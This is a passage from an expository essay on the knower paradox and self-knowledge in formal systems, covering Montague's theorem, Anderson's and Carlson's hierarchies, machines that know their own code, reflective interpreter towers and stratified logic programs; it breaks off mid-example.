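2. K(⌜κ⌝) → κ, by Truth. Call this sentence E.
3. κ, from lines 1 and 2. If the agent knew κ, then κ would hold by line 2, and by line 1 the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know κ, and κ holds by line 1.
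4. K(⌜E → κ⌝), by Arithmetic, because line 3 derives κ from E using only line 1 and logic.
5. K(⌜E⌝), by Trust.
6. K(⌜κ⌝), from lines 4 and 5 by Closure.
7. ¬K(⌜κ⌝), from lines 1 and 3.

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (Gorbow, 2023) also gives a version from 1963 that assumes only Truth and the rule that the agent knows whatever the theory proves. Line 3 proves κ, so by this rule the agent knows κ, which again contradicts line 7.

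*A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (2014) points out that Tarski's theorem is a special case of Montague's theorem. A truth predicate that satisfies the T-schema also satisfies all four principles, so Montague's theorem rules it out. But a predicate can satisfy the four principles without satisfying the T-schema, because they do not require the agent to know every truth. According to *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, the principles are inconsistent however we interpret the predicate K, so the theorem also covers "necessary" and "provable".

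### Which principle is at fault?

The proof of the contradiction uses Closure only once, so it does not require the agent to know all the consequences of what it knows, which no one does. *The surprise examination or unexpected hanging paradox* observes that it is enough to assume the agent knows the conclusion of one particular proof, which we can write out for it. Arithmetic is also used only once. An agent that can follow a few lines of logic therefore knows enough for the contradiction to arise.

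Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that giving up Truth and speaking instead of belief, which can be false, doesn't help. Lines 4 to 6 do not use Truth, so an agent that trusts all its beliefs comes to believe κ. Suppose that whenever it believes something, it also believes that it does. Then it believes that it believes κ. But from κ and line 1 it infers that it does not believe κ, so its beliefs contradict each other and, by Closure, it believes everything. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) concludes that mere belief in one's own soundness is "already deadly" for predicates.

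Gorbow keeps Truth but expresses it with a truth predicate. His theory KT has one knowledge predicate for all sentences, and in it any sentence the agent knows is true, where "true" is the truth predicate of the theory FS. Line 2 then becomes K(⌜κ⌝) → True(⌜κ⌝). To get to line 3, we would also need "if κ is true, then κ". In FS we can infer φ once we have proved that φ is true, but we don't have "if φ is true, then φ" for every φ, so the proof fails at line 3. KT is consistent, but because it extends FS, it too proves every instance of some claim about numbers and the negation of the general claim.

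*Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) shows that weakening Trust can also restore consistency while leaving Truth intact. Everything the agent knows is then true, but the agent does not know every instance of this fact. If K means "provable in PA", Trust has to fail by Löb's theorem. This is a reason to doubt Trust independently of the knower paradox, at least for an agent whose knowledge consists of what it can prove.

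### Knowledge in levels

In 1983 the philosopher C. Anthony Anderson replaced the single predicate K with a series K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on. De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack’s Criteria*, describe the construction:

1. The agent knows a sentence at level 0 if a weak theory of arithmetic proves it.
2. Add to this theory every instance of K₀(⌜φ⌝) → φ. The agent knows at level 1 whatever the larger theory proves.
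3. Add every instance of K₁(⌜φ⌝) → φ. The agent knows at level 2 whatever this theory proves, and so on.

Truth, Arithmetic and Closure hold at every level, and whatever the agent knows at one level it also knows at the next. Trust, however, now connects two levels. The agent knows at level 1 that whatever it knows at level 0 is true, but it does not know this at level 0. Let κ₀ be the knower sentence for level 0. The proof now runs as follows:

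1. κ₀ ↔ ¬K₀(⌜κ₀⌝), by the diagonal lemma.
2. K₀(⌜κ₀⌝) → κ₀, by Truth. Call this sentence E₀.
3. κ₀, from lines 1 and 2.
4. K₀(⌜E₀ → κ₀⌝), by Arithmetic.
5. K₁(⌜E₀⌝), by the new form of Trust.
6. K₁(⌜κ₀⌝), from lines 4 and 5 by Closure at level 1.
7. ¬K₀(⌜κ₀⌝), from lines 1 and 3.

The old proof stops at line 5 because it would need K₀(⌜E₀⌝), which is false: the arithmetic at level 0 has no axioms about K₀ from which to prove E₀. Lines 6 and 7 are compatible, since the agent knows κ₀ at level 1 but not at level 0. Level 1 has its own knower sentence, which the agent knows at level 2. Anderson, following John Myhill, introduces the levels because the agent may be unable to know a sentence at one level and yet find a proof of it. By understanding the proof, the agent comes to know the sentence at the next level.

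Unlike Tarski's True₁, which does not cover the liar λ₁, Anderson's K₀ can apply to any sentence, including κ₀, and the levels limit only what the agent knows. Brian Skyrms published a hierarchy closer to Tarski's in 1978. Its predicate "provable" applies only to names of sentences from lower levels, and these names have no connection to the codes of arithmetic, so the diagonal lemma cannot produce a knower sentence. De Vos and colleagues object that this excludes too much, including the harmless sentence that is equivalent to its own unprovability.

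Whether knowledge comes in levels is a separate question. Poggiolesi (2008), in *Three Solutions to the Knower Paradox*, argues that Anderson's solution rests on an incorrect argument because it switches between two notions of proof without a reason. De Vos and colleagues reply with a series of theories that starts with Peano arithmetic, where each later theory adds the axiom that the one before it is consistent. If they are all consistent, each theory proves something that the one before it cannot. De Vos and colleagues find it natural to call these theories levels of knowledge, but they admit that no one has yet justified several levels independently of the paradox. Dean and Kurokawa, in *The Paradox of the Knower revisited*, accept a distinction between levels of knowledge but see no case for Anderson's uniform hierarchy.

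The reply is persuasive for a machine that derives everything from a list of axioms, because the index then shows which axioms the machine used. It is less clear what index to give something a person learned from a newspaper. The agent also faces the same limit as a speaker in Tarski's hierarchy. It can state that whatever it knows at level 5 is true, but it has no single sentence for "whatever I know at any level is true".

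Early researchers in artificial intelligence also used hierarchies of languages to represent reasoning and belief. In 1980 Richard Weyhrauch described FOL, a proof-checking program that could hold both a theory and a metatheory about its sentences and proofs, with rules for carrying results between them. A few years later Kurt Konolige represented each agent's beliefs as a theory in an object language and used a metalanguage to describe what the agent could derive from them. Beliefs about beliefs required a further language. This work is now mainly of historical interest, but the question of how to write "the agent believes that" in a formal language remained.

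### Knowledge as an operator

Most logics of knowledge avoid the paradox without levels. They treat "the agent knows that" as an operator, which attaches to a sentence, as "not" does. We write Kφ, without quotation marks. A predicate attaches to the name of a sentence instead. The diagonal lemma needs a formula with a blank for a number, and an operator has no such blank, so the lemma cannot produce κ.

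The four principles are then consistent. If we read Kφ as φ, Truth and Trust both become "if φ, then φ", and the other two principles are equally trivial. This reading makes the agent omniscient, but one reading that satisfies the principles is enough to prove that they are consistent. A more natural reading is that the agent knows φ if φ holds in every situation that the agent cannot rule out.

Grim (1993) quotes Montague and Hilary Putnam, who both thought necessity causes no paradox when we treat it as an operator. Grim calls the received view, that predicates lead to paradox and operators don't, "at least seriously incomplete". The hierarchies of Skyrms and Anderson show that some predicates are safe. Operators can also lead to paradox if we add a new sentence p and the axiom p ↔ ¬Kp, and assume that the agent knows this axiom, because Montague's proof then works for the operator K too.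 Operators are usually safe only because we cannot construct such a p in the language.

This safety has a price. Suppose a robot wants to state "I know everything that anyone told me today." With Told(x) for "someone told me x today", a predicate can express this:

∀x (Told(x) → K(x)).

Here x ranges over the codes of sentences. An operator cannot attach to x, because x is not a sentence. If the robot has a list of today's messages, it can write "I know φ₁, and I know φ₂" and so on, but it cannot make the general claim about messages it has not seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* gives a similar everyday example, "Jack believes everything Jill believes." Adding variables that stand for propositions instead of names lets us express such sentences again, but the resulting logic is stronger than the usual logic of knowledge.

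Predicates are therefore useful for agents that have to reason about whole bodies of information, but general statements also reintroduce self-reference. Bolander observes that if one of an agent's sentences is about all the agent's sentences, then it is also about itself.

### Principles for safe sentences only

In 1988 Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proposed a compromise. They kept the predicate K but asserted the four principles only for a safe class of sentences, the regular ones. The definition, in the version that Bolander gives, builds them up in steps:

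- Every formula that does not contain K is regular.
- Combining regular formulas with "not", "and", "some" or "all" gives a regular formula.
- If φ is regular, so is K(⌜φ⌝).

A program can decide whether a sentence is regular by reading it. Wherever K occurs, a quoted formula must follow, and the program then checks the inside of the quotation in the same way. If K applies to a variable or to a number that has to be calculated, the sentence is not regular. These examples, three of which come from Bolander, use K for belief in the second and third rows:

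| Sentence | What K applies to | Regular? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knows Mike's telephone number | the quoted formula "Mike's telephone number is x" | yes |
| Agent 1 believes that agent 2 is right about when the train leaves | quoted formulas about the departure time | yes |
| The user believes that the system only utters what it believes | a variable for whatever the system utters | no |
| κ | the number sub(e, e), which the diagonal lemma uses | no |

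In the first row, x stands for a telephone number and occurs inside the quotation, so K does not apply to x itself.

The four principles are consistent for regular sentences, and so are the principles for belief that Thomason proved inconsistent in general. We can see why by evaluating sentences from the inside out. The value of K(⌜φ⌝) can depend on φ alone, and φ has one fewer layer of K, so after finitely many steps we reach formulas without K. We can therefore give K(⌜φ⌝) the same value as φ for every regular φ, and all four principles then hold for regular sentences. The nesting depth of K works as a level, even though there is only one predicate. The diagonal lemma still produces κ, but the theory does not include Truth for κ, so Montague's proof stops at line 2.

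Des Rivières and Levesque proved their result by translating from a logic that treats knowledge as an operator, which suggests how little the regular sentences add. They still exclude "I know everything that anyone told me today." In 1998 Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus found a larger class that includes a restricted form of this claim. K may apply to a variable x if a condition P(x) limits what x can stand for. In Bolander's version of their proof, P holds of exactly the regular sentences. The robot can then state:

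∀x (P(x) → (Told(x) → K(x))).

This covers every regular sentence that anyone told the robot, but not messages that are themselves general claims about knowledge, such as "The system only utters what it knows." A program can again check whether a sentence is in the class by reading it, but the robot's general claims still apply only to sentences of a simpler kind.

Bolander extends the class further by allowing K(x) without the condition P(x), provided that K(x) is not inside a negation. The class then includes "I know something about love" but not "There is something about love that I don't know". He proves that the T-schema is consistent for all sentences in this class. Truth follows because it is half of the schema, but Trust doesn't follow in general. Trust is about sentences of the form "if the agent knows φ, then φ". Written with "not" and "and", such a sentence becomes "not (the agent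 knows φ and not φ)". All of φ is now inside a negation, which can take the sentence out of the class. The robot's unrestricted claim about today's messages is also outside the class, because Bolander defines "all" as "not some not".

He also shows that the class cannot grow much further, with an example that we can apply to the robot. Suppose the only thing anyone told the robot today is M, "You do not know everything that anyone told you today", and the robot knows this. Then M is true if and only if the robot does not know M. This is the knower sentence without codes or the diagonal lemma, and the four principles lead to the same contradiction. But if someone also falsely told the robot that the black box is on the table, M is true because the robot cannot know a falsehood, and the robot can know M without paradox. Any test based only on the wording of M has to exclude it in both cases.

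## Can a machine know its own program and also know that it is right?

The operator "the agent knows that" avoids the knower paradox because the diagonal lemma does not apply to it. A machine that knows its own program loses this protection. It can translate "I know φ" into "my program will eventually print φ", which is a statement of arithmetic, and the lemma applies to arithmetic. In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt asked whether a machine can know that it is a machine and also know that whatever it knows is true.

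J. R. Lucas and later Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorems that no machine can match a human mathematician, because the mathematician can always see that some sentence the machine cannot prove is true. To see that the sentence is true, the mathematician has to know which machine it is and that the machine makes no mistakes. Reinhardt examined what happens when a machine makes the same two claims about itself.

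### What the machine is

The machine is a theory T in the language of arithmetic with an operator K. A computer can list the theorems of T, and Kφ means that φ is one of them. The mathematician Samuel Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, sets out the usual axioms, known as epistemic arithmetic. They include two principles from Montague's theorem, Truth (Kφ → φ) and Closure (K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ)), along with these:

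- Logic: Kφ, for every φ that is true whatever its symbols mean.
- Introspection: Kφ → KKφ.
- Arithmetic: the axioms of PA, with induction for formulas that contain K.
- The machine knows all of the above. In particular, it knows every instance of Truth.

T is true if all its axioms hold under this reading of K. This is hard to check, because the truth of an axiom about K depends on what all the axioms prove together. For example, "if I know that 1 = 0, then 1 = 0" holds only if T as a whole is consistent.

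### Some program, or this program

*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) separates three claims, following Reinhardt. Here "K = e" means "program e lists exactly what the machine knows".

| Thesis | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| weak | ∃e (K = e) | Some program lists what the machine knows |
| strong | K ∃e (K = e) | The machine knows that some program does |
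| super strong | ∃e K(K = e) | There is a particular program of which the machine knows this |

The difference between the last two is like the difference between knowing that someone won the lottery and knowing who won. The weak thesis holds for T by definition, but the super strong thesis contradicts epistemic arithmetic. We can show the contradiction with Alexander's example, the statement "program x runs forever". Suppose that, for some particular e, the machine knows that program e lists exactly those x for which the machine knows this statement. By the recursion theorem, there is a program d that searches e's list for its own number and stops if it finds it.

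1. d runs forever if and only if d is not on the list, by the construction of d.
2. The machine knows that d runs forever if and only if d is on the list, by its knowledge of its program.
3. If the machine knows that d runs forever, then d runs forever, by Truth.
4. d runs forever. If the machine knew this, d would be on the list and would stop, contrary to line 3. So the machine does not know it, d is not on the list, and d never stops.
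5. The machine knows lines 1 to 3 and can derive line 4 from them. So it knows that d runs forever.
6. By line 2, d is on the list, so it stops. This contradicts line 4.

This is the argument of Montague's theorem, with d in place of the knower sentence. A theory can contain all these axioms, but it cannot be true. If e is the wrong program, the axiom about e is false. If e is the right one, d stops, and arithmetic can prove this by following the computation. The theory then proves both that d stops and that it doesn't.

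*The Rule of Global Necessitation* summarizes a result of this kind as "a machine cannot know its own code." This summary is incomplete because the proof also needs line 3. A machine that knows its own code but does not know that it is truthful cannot reach line 4.

### Carlson's theorem

Reinhardt conjectured that the strong thesis, unlike the super strong one, is compatible with epistemic arithmetic. Timothy Carlson published a proof in 2000. As Alexander (2013), in *Fast-collapsing theories*, restates the theorem, the theory has the axioms above and, for every formula φ, one more:

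∃e ∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e),

where W_e is the set of numbers that program e lists. The machine knows these axioms too. Carlson proved that this theory is true, so a truthful machine can know both that it is truthful and that it is some machine. ("Some machine" is slightly generous, because each φ has an axiom of its own, and nothing in the axioms states that a single program serves for all of them.)

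The proof about d now fails at line 5. The machine can still reason about whichever program lists its knowledge, and it can conclude that some program runs forever without the machine knowing that it does. But it cannot identify that program, because it would need the number e to construct d.

Gödel's second theorem does not rule out Carlson's machine either. By Truth, the machine knows "I do not know that 1 = 0", so in one sense it knows that it is consistent. But the theorem is about an arithmetic sentence that describes a particular program, and the machine cannot translate its knowledge into that sentence.

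### Knowledge in stages

In Carlson's proof, the new axioms about programs are easy to verify because they hold for any theory whose theorems a computer can list. Kφ → φ is harder to verify because we need to know that every theorem of T is true, which is what we set out to prove.

Carlson broke this circle by dividing knowledge into stages. He replaced K with operators K^α, one for each ordinal α in a certain range, and Alexander suggests reading K^α φ as knowledge of φ after time α. More exactly, K^α φ means that φ follows from those axioms whose indices are all below α, and φ itself may contain only indices below α. The axiom K^α φ → φ has the index α, so the machine can use it only at later stages. Transfinite induction now proves the axioms true:

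1. Suppose that all axioms with indices below α are true.
2. If K^α φ holds, then φ follows from those axioms, so φ is true.
3. Hence K^α φ → φ is true as well, and the induction can continue.

Anderson's hierarchy of knowledge works similarly, but Carlson's machine has only one operator, K, so the proof must remove the indices by the end.

Alexander's simpler proof of a weaker theorem shows how to remove them. It uses the ordinals below ω·ω, which is the first ordinal after all of ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on. The indexed theory is uniform, which means that an axiom remains an axiom if we replace its indices with others in the same order. Suppose φ contains only the index 2, and a proof of φ uses the indices 2, ω and ω + 7. If we replace ω with 3 and ω + 7 with 4, we still have a proof of φ, but all its indices are finite, so the machine already knew φ at stage ω.

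The same argument works at ω·2, ω·3 and so on. So once one of these stages covers a sentence, later stages add nothing about it. Alexander calls this collapse. We can now add these indices to any sentence about K, working from the innermost K outward, so that KK(1 = 0) becomes K^(ω·2) K^ω (1 = 0). Because of the collapse, the indexed sentence is true if and only if the original is, and the truth of the indexed theory carries over to T.

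The price of the simpler proof is that the machine knows less about its own reasoning. Here is an instance of Closure with indices:

K¹(K⁰(1 = 0) → 1 = 0) → (K¹K⁰(1 = 0) → K⁰(1 = 0)).

Both premises are about stage 1, but the conclusion is about stage 0, when the machine may not yet have been able to derive it. Alexander's machine therefore knows Closure only for cases where K is nested no deeper in φ than in ψ, although Closure holds in every case. His theory also drops Introspection.

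Carlson's theorem keeps both in full. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander 2020) extends a version of its proof to many theories. In that version, the indexed theory contains axioms stating that certain stages agree, so when we lower the indices in a proof, we must preserve this pattern of agreement as well as the order. Carlson found the necessary structure in the ordinals below ε₀·ω, where collapse happens at the multiples of ε₀.

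### A machine that knows its code

Alexander also proved that a machine can know its exact program if it gives up knowing that it is truthful. His construction needs no ordinals:

1. For each number n, let Σ(n) be a theory with Logic, Closure, Introspection and Arithmetic, but without Truth. Add for every formula φ the axiom that the machine knows φ(x) if and only if program n lists x together with the code of φ. Add also a technical axiom about logic with numbers filled in, and let the machine know all these axioms.
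2. Given n, a computer can list everything that follows from Σ(n). By the recursion theorem, there is an n for which program n itself produces this list.
3. For this n, every axiom is true. The axioms about the program are true by the choice of n, and Closure is true because whatever follows from theorems is a theorem. None of these checks assumes that the theorems are true.
4. Since the axioms are true, so are all the theorems. Hence Kφ → φ holds for every φ.

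The machine is therefore truthful, but it does not know this, even in simple cases. If it knew "I do not know that 1 = 0", it could use its code to turn this into the arithmetic sentence that expresses its consistency, but Gödel's second theorem rules out its knowing that sentence. We know the machine is consistent because we accept the proof above, which starts from outside the machine.

### Theories that describe one another

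*Self-referential theories* studies families of theories that refer to themselves and one another. Alexander leaves out knowing agents, which he considers a philosophical distraction. A theory is untrue if it contains axioms stating that it is true and that a specific program lists its theorems, along with some mild further axioms. The argument about d proves this for a theory with the axioms of epistemic arithmetic. Alexander gives a second proof that requires less knowledge of logic but adds a vocabulary for ordinals.

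In this vocabulary, numbers name ordinals. The number 0 names the ordinal 0. If n names α, then 2ⁿ names α + 1. If program e always finishes and outputs only names, then 3·5ᵉ names the least upper bound of the ordinals its outputs name. Each theory contains Peano arithmetic and these three rules. A theory's height is the least ordinal greater than every ordinal for which the theory proves that some number is a name.

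Suppose that A and B are true theories, and that A proves of a specific program that it lists the numbers B proves to be names. Suppose also that A proves that all these numbers really are names.

1. From B's list, one can construct a program k that always finishes and outputs exactly the numbers on the list. A can prove that k does this.
2. So A proves that k outputs only names.
3. By the third rule, A proves that 3·5ᵏ is a name. The ordinal it names is the height of B.
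4. So the height of A is greater than the height of B.

If A and B were the same theory, its height would be greater than itself. So no true theory can have both its own program and a guarantee of its own truth, even if the guarantee covers only names of ordinals. An endless chain of true theories, each with a program and a guarantee of truth for the next, is also impossible, because their heights would form an infinite decreasing sequence of ordinals, and no such sequence exists. The ordering into levels here follows from the assumption that the theories are true, whereas Tarski and Anderson imposed their levels as a rule.

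Two families of true theories almost fit the pattern. Both require a well-founded ordering of the theories, and a computer must be able to list the comparisons in that ordering.

| What a theory contains about | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|
| lower theories | exact program, truth | exact program, truth |
| itself | exact program | truth, and that it has some program |
| higher theories | exact program | that each has some program |

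The first family extends Alexander's machine that knows its code, and the second extends Carlson's. Alexander proves the first family true by using the recursion theorem to find a single program for all the theories, then working upwards through the ordering. The second family needs indexed operators again because each theory also contains its own Truth axioms.

Without the vocabulary for ordinals, the ordering need not be well-founded. Alexander proves that some orderings with endless descending chains also have true families of both kinds. His indirect proof does not produce an example. If only well-founded orderings had such families, we could define "well-founded" for these orderings using just arithmetic and a truth predicate for arithmetic, which is known to be impossible. Similarly, Kripke's descending hierarchy of languages could exist only because its languages could not describe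 the descent.

### What a self-modelling system has to give up

Knowing the program looks like the natural choice for software, since any program can contain its own text. But the contradiction arises only if the system also knows that this text generates exactly what it knows. A robot could know that it is truthful, store its own source code in a file, and stay consistent as long as it had not established that the file describes the reasoning it is now using.

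Suppose an engineer then tells Carlson's machine, "Program e lists what you know." Adding this sentence to its axioms gives the machine new theorems, so program e lists what the machine knew before the addition. The machine falls into the forbidden pattern if it takes the sentence to be about its present knowledge, but there is no conflict if it takes the sentence to be about its earlier knowledge. In that case, the new machine is related to the old one as a higher theory is to a lower one in the second family.

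All these results assume a heavily idealised machine that knows every logical consequence of its axioms, including those whose shortest proof would take longer than the age of the universe. A real computer has proved only finitely many sentences at any time. A slow system can still reach the contradiction, because the proof about d is only a few lines long. The positive results are further from practice. They give no bound on how long the machine needs to reach a piece of knowledge, and a single false theorem makes a machine of Carlson's kind untrue. None of these results allows for degrees of confidence. A system that assigns a one per cent chance to a mistake somewhere in its own proofs does not assert the Truth axioms, so neither Carlson's theorem nor the impossibility result applies to it.

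## How would an agent observe itself in layers?

An engineer can also apply the idea of levels to something more modest than the idealised knowledge of Carlson's and Alexander's machines, namely the records that a machine keeps of its own activity. Take the robot that moves blocks around on a floor, and divide its program into layers:

- Layer 0 acts in the world. It moves boxes and writes a record of each move.
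- Layer 1 reads layer 0's records and writes its own, for example that layer 0 dropped the black box twice today.
- Layer 2 reads layer 1's records, for example to check that layer 1 counted correctly.

More layers can follow, and each can read records from any lower layer but not its own. Layer 1 can mark a record as incorrect only if the record comes from layer 0, so no record can mark itself as incorrect. The restriction applies only to records, so each layer could still contain its own program text, as a quine does.

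### Observers of observers

In *Observers, observations and referencing in physics theories*, Ben-Ya'acov proposes the same arrangement for observers in physics. Ben-Ya'acov writes a↘x for the observation of a physical phenomenon x from a point of view a. Observing this observation from a further point of view b gives b↘(a↘x). Observations of the form a↘x belong to level A, b↘(a↘x) to level B, c↘(b↘(a↘x)) to level C, and so on. Ben-Ya'acov's rule is that from any level one can observe only observations of lower levels, never those of the same level.

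Ben-Ya'acov illustrates this with Rubin's vase, a drawing that looks like either a white cup or two black faces. At level A, a viewer sees the cup when she attends to the white area (a₁) and the faces when she attends to the black area (a₂). She can also notice her attention switching between them, which is the level-B observation b↘{a₁↘x, a₂↘x}. He treats light in the same way. One kind of detector reveals waves and another reveals particles, and he places at level B the insight that the choice of detector decides which we find. This example is less convincing than the vase. Quantum mechanics predicts the results of both detectors from one set of equations, so the physicist needed a better theory of light and detectors, which does not obviously require a second level of observation.

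Ben-Ya'acov concludes from the hierarchy that no theory of physics can be complete. He argues that each level adds insights that the lower levels lack, and that the levels may go on for ever, so no finite number of principles can cover them all. This last step does not follow, because a finite description can cover infinitely many cases. Tarski's clauses for "and", "not" and "all", for example, are the same at every level of his hierarchy. Gödel's theorem does show that some theories remain incomplete however often we add new axioms, but only under conditions that Ben-Ya'acov sets aside. He relies on self-reference alone, and quines show that self-reference is not enough to make a system incomplete.

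Cyberneticists and sociologists call the observation of observations second-order observation. The physicist and cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster started from the eye's blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the retina and there are no receptors. We don't see a black patch there. In *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* (1979), he writes that "we do not see that we do not see." He calls this a second-order deficiency and thinks that only a second-order therapy can overcome it. But he does not ask for a hierarchy of observers. In a passage reproduced by the Virtual Laboratory Wiki, he considers whether observing our own observing brings back the paradoxes that Russell's types had excluded. He answers "Yes and No!" and trusts two new formal tools, a calculus of infinite recursions and a calculus of self-reference.

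The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann regarded second-order observation as a defining feature of modern society. *On Second-Order Observation and Genuine Pretending* (2017) cites credit-rating agencies and academic peer review as examples. An investor who relies on a rating observes how the agency observes a company, and may never look at the company. For Luhmann, to observe something is to distinguish it from everything else, and nobody can examine a distinction while using it. Someone else can examine it, but only by using another distinction, which has its own blind spot. *Self observation symbols*, a short text in the same tradition, adds that someone who observes himself sees only what he once was. Luhmann's observers have no fixed ranks, since two rating agencies could rate each other, but in the layered robot, layer 1 observes layer 0 and never the other way round.

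None of these writers proves that an observer cannot observe its own observations. Ben-Ya'acov states it as a rule, von Foerster generalises from a fact about the eye, and Luhmann's blind spot follows from his definition of observation. Taken literally, the claim is false for machines, since an ordinary program can open its own log file and read the entries. If it also logs each reading, the newest entry is always missing from what it has just read, but this is a delay, not a contradiction. Whether part of a physical system could record the complete present state of the whole is a separate question. Layers are therefore a design choice, and the reason to use them is that it is easy to check that a layered design is safe.

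### A tower of interpreters

Programmers have built systems of this general kind since the 1980s. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (Smith, 1982) presents 3-Lisp, a version of the language Lisp whose interpreter is written in 3-Lisp. This interpreter needs a second copy to run it, that copy needs a third, and so on, so each 3-Lisp program has an infinite tower of interpreters above it.

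Des Rivières (1983), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, a draft of a paper that des Rivières and Smith (1984) published under the same title, numbers the levels. The user's program is at level 0, the interpreter that runs it is at level 1, and so on. While it runs the program, the interpreter at level 1 keeps track of three things:

- the expression that it is working on;
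- the environment, a list of what each variable stands for;
- the continuation, which specifies what to do with the result.

An ordinary program has no access to this information. A 3-Lisp program can call a *reflective procedure*, which runs at level 1 and receives all three items as ordinary data. The procedure can inspect them, change them and let level 0 continue from the altered state. For example, a programmer can use one to let a program abandon a calculation if something goes wrong. The procedure saves the continuation, and if there is a problem later, the program passes a result directly to the saved continuation and drops the calculation in progress.

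Smith insists that a self-model must have effects like these. He gives the example of a canoeist who capsizes and works out that he should have leaned downstream. The insight is worthless if he paddles the same way next time, and he could not have reached it if he had forgotten what he was doing when he capsized. So information has to travel up the layers, and changes have to travel back down. Any program can simulate an interpreter for its own language, but changes to the simulation do not affect the program. Smith concludes that reflection has to be part of the language from the start and cannot be added later as an ordinary program.

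Like a program that reads its own log, a 3-Lisp program never inspects its present state. When it reflects, it obtains a description of its state "just a moment earlier", as Smith puts it. The reflecting code runs in its own environment, which it does not inspect. Smith compares this to two people who interrupt a conversation to define a disputed word. They have to use other words, whose meanings they take for granted.

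Des Rivières shows that a finite machine can run an infinite tower of interpreters, because almost all the levels do nothing except run another copy of the standard interpreter. He calls these levels boring. When an ordinary program runs, only level 1 is interesting, because the interpreters at level 2 and above process only standard interpreter code. If the program calls a reflective procedure, level 2 has to process the user's code as well. Des Rivières defines a program's degree of introspection as the number of the highest level that is not boring. A conventional implementation can run any program of degree 1. It can run a program of degree n with n − 1 real copies of the interpreter between it and the program.

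We usually don't know the degree in advance, so the machine starts as if it were 1. If the program turns out to need more, the machine can start again with one more copy of the interpreter. A better method is to compute the state that the extra copy would have reached by now and continue from there. Removing a copy once it seems to have become boring again is harder, because the user's code may have left behind something that will only take effect later, which des Rivières compares to a time bomb. A program whose degree is infinite never finishes, like a procedure that calls itself without end.

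*The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (Wand and Friedman, 1988) describes the tower without using reflection, so the tower does not depend on any mysterious power of self-knowledge. It does not prevent paradox the way Tarski's levels do. Smith wants a whole process, rather than a single sentence, to refer to itself, and says that his levels exclude self-referring expressions "practically if not formally". Because a reflective procedure can change the program it examines, programmers can still write 3-Lisp programs that frustrate predictions about themselves.

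That last danger comes from the interaction between levels. Bracha and Ungar (2004), in *Mirrors*, recommend a stricter separation for practical reasons. In the language Java, every object can report its class, and the class can list its own methods. An object that represents a car therefore also provides information about how the program represents cars. Bracha and Ungar would move this second function to separate objects called mirrors. To examine a car object, a program would first get a mirror of it and then query the mirror. They call this principle stratification.

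Because of this separation, a small device can run the program without the mirrors, a programmer can add or remove mirrors while the program is running, and the same tool can inspect a program on another computer. Bracha and Ungar advise against running a debugger on the same Java virtual machine (the software that runs Java programs) as the program it examines. The debugger has to stop the program to examine it, and it may stop something that it needs itself, in which case both wait for ever. A tool that only lists classes and methods can safely inspect the machine it runs on because it does not have to stop anything, so the debugger's problem comes from interference rather than from self-observation.

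### Finding the layers in a set of rules

Logic programming has a test for whether a given agent is safe from contradiction, which 3-Lisp and mirrors lack. A logic program consists of facts and rules such as "p if q and not r", from which a computer derives whatever follows. Here, "not r" means that the computer cannot derive r. The test comes from *Towards a Theory of Declarative Knowledge* (Apt, Blair and Walker, 1988). *Classification of Perfect Models* (Apt and Blair, 1990) credits Allen Van Gelder with introducing the same class of programs, those that pass the test.

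Negation makes it unclear what a program means. A model of a program is a set of statements that makes all its rules hold, and a model is *minimal* if no smaller part of it is also a model. The program with the single rule "p if not q" has two minimal models, {p} and {q}, but only {p} makes sense, because no rule gives a reason to believe q. Apt and colleagues therefore look for a minimal model that is also *supported*, which means that each statement in it is a fact or the conclusion of a rule whose conditions hold. Support alone would let p justify itself through the rule "p if p", which minimality excludes.

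Their solution is to use "not" only with relations that the program has already finished working out. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a point for each relation in the program. This is the dependency graph.
2. If a rule for p mentions q, draw an arrow from p to q. Mark the arrow as negative if the rule contains "not q".
3. Look for loops. If any loop contains a negative arrow, reject the program.
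4. Otherwise, give each relation a number. If p has an arrow to q, the number of q must not be higher than that of p, and if the arrow is negative, it must be lower. Relations with the same number form a *stratum*.
5. Start with the lowest stratum and apply its rules until they yield nothing new. Treat everything that remains underived as false, and move to the next stratum.

Apt and colleagues prove that step 4 always succeeds if step 3 finds no forbidden loop, and that step 5 produces a minimal and supported model. They also prove that the numbers we choose in step 4 do not affect the result. Relations that depend on one another always share a stratum, so we can move them only as a group. Two valid orders can differ only in how they arrange groups that do not depend on each other. Swapping two adjacent groups of this kind does not change what the program derives, and enough swaps turn one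 order into the other. Each program that passes the test therefore has one intended model. If the program has no functions that build new objects out of old ones, the computation always finishes.

Here is an invented example, in which a robot with three layers has orders to lift a black box and a red one:

```
ordered(black)     ordered(red)     heavy(red)

lifted(x)  if  ordered(x) and not heavy(x)      (layer 0)
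flagged(x) if  ordered(x) and not lifted(x)     (layer 1)
excused(x) if  flagged(x) and heavy(x)          (layer 2)
passed(x)  if  ordered(x) and not flagged(x)    (layer 2)
```

Layer 0 lifts any box that it has orders to lift, unless the box is heavy. Layer 1 flags each box that layer 0 should have lifted but did not. Layer 2 reviews the flags. It excuses layer 0 if the box was heavy, and passes a box that has no flag. The graph has negative arrows from lifted to heavy, from flagged to lifted and from passed to flagged. It contains no loops, so the program passes the test:

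| Stratum | Relations | New statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ordered, heavy | the three facts |
| 1 | lifted | lifted(black) |
| 2 | flagged | flagged(red) |
| 3 | excused, passed | excused(red), passed(black) |

The order matters. If we applied layer 1's rule before layer 0's, the computer would not yet have derived that the robot lifts the black box, so it would flag both boxes. No later rule would remove the mistaken flag.

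The test is more lenient than the design with which we started, in which no layer reads its own records. Suppose we add a rule to layer 1 that flags any box underneath a flagged box:

flagged(y) if flagged(x) and on(x, y).

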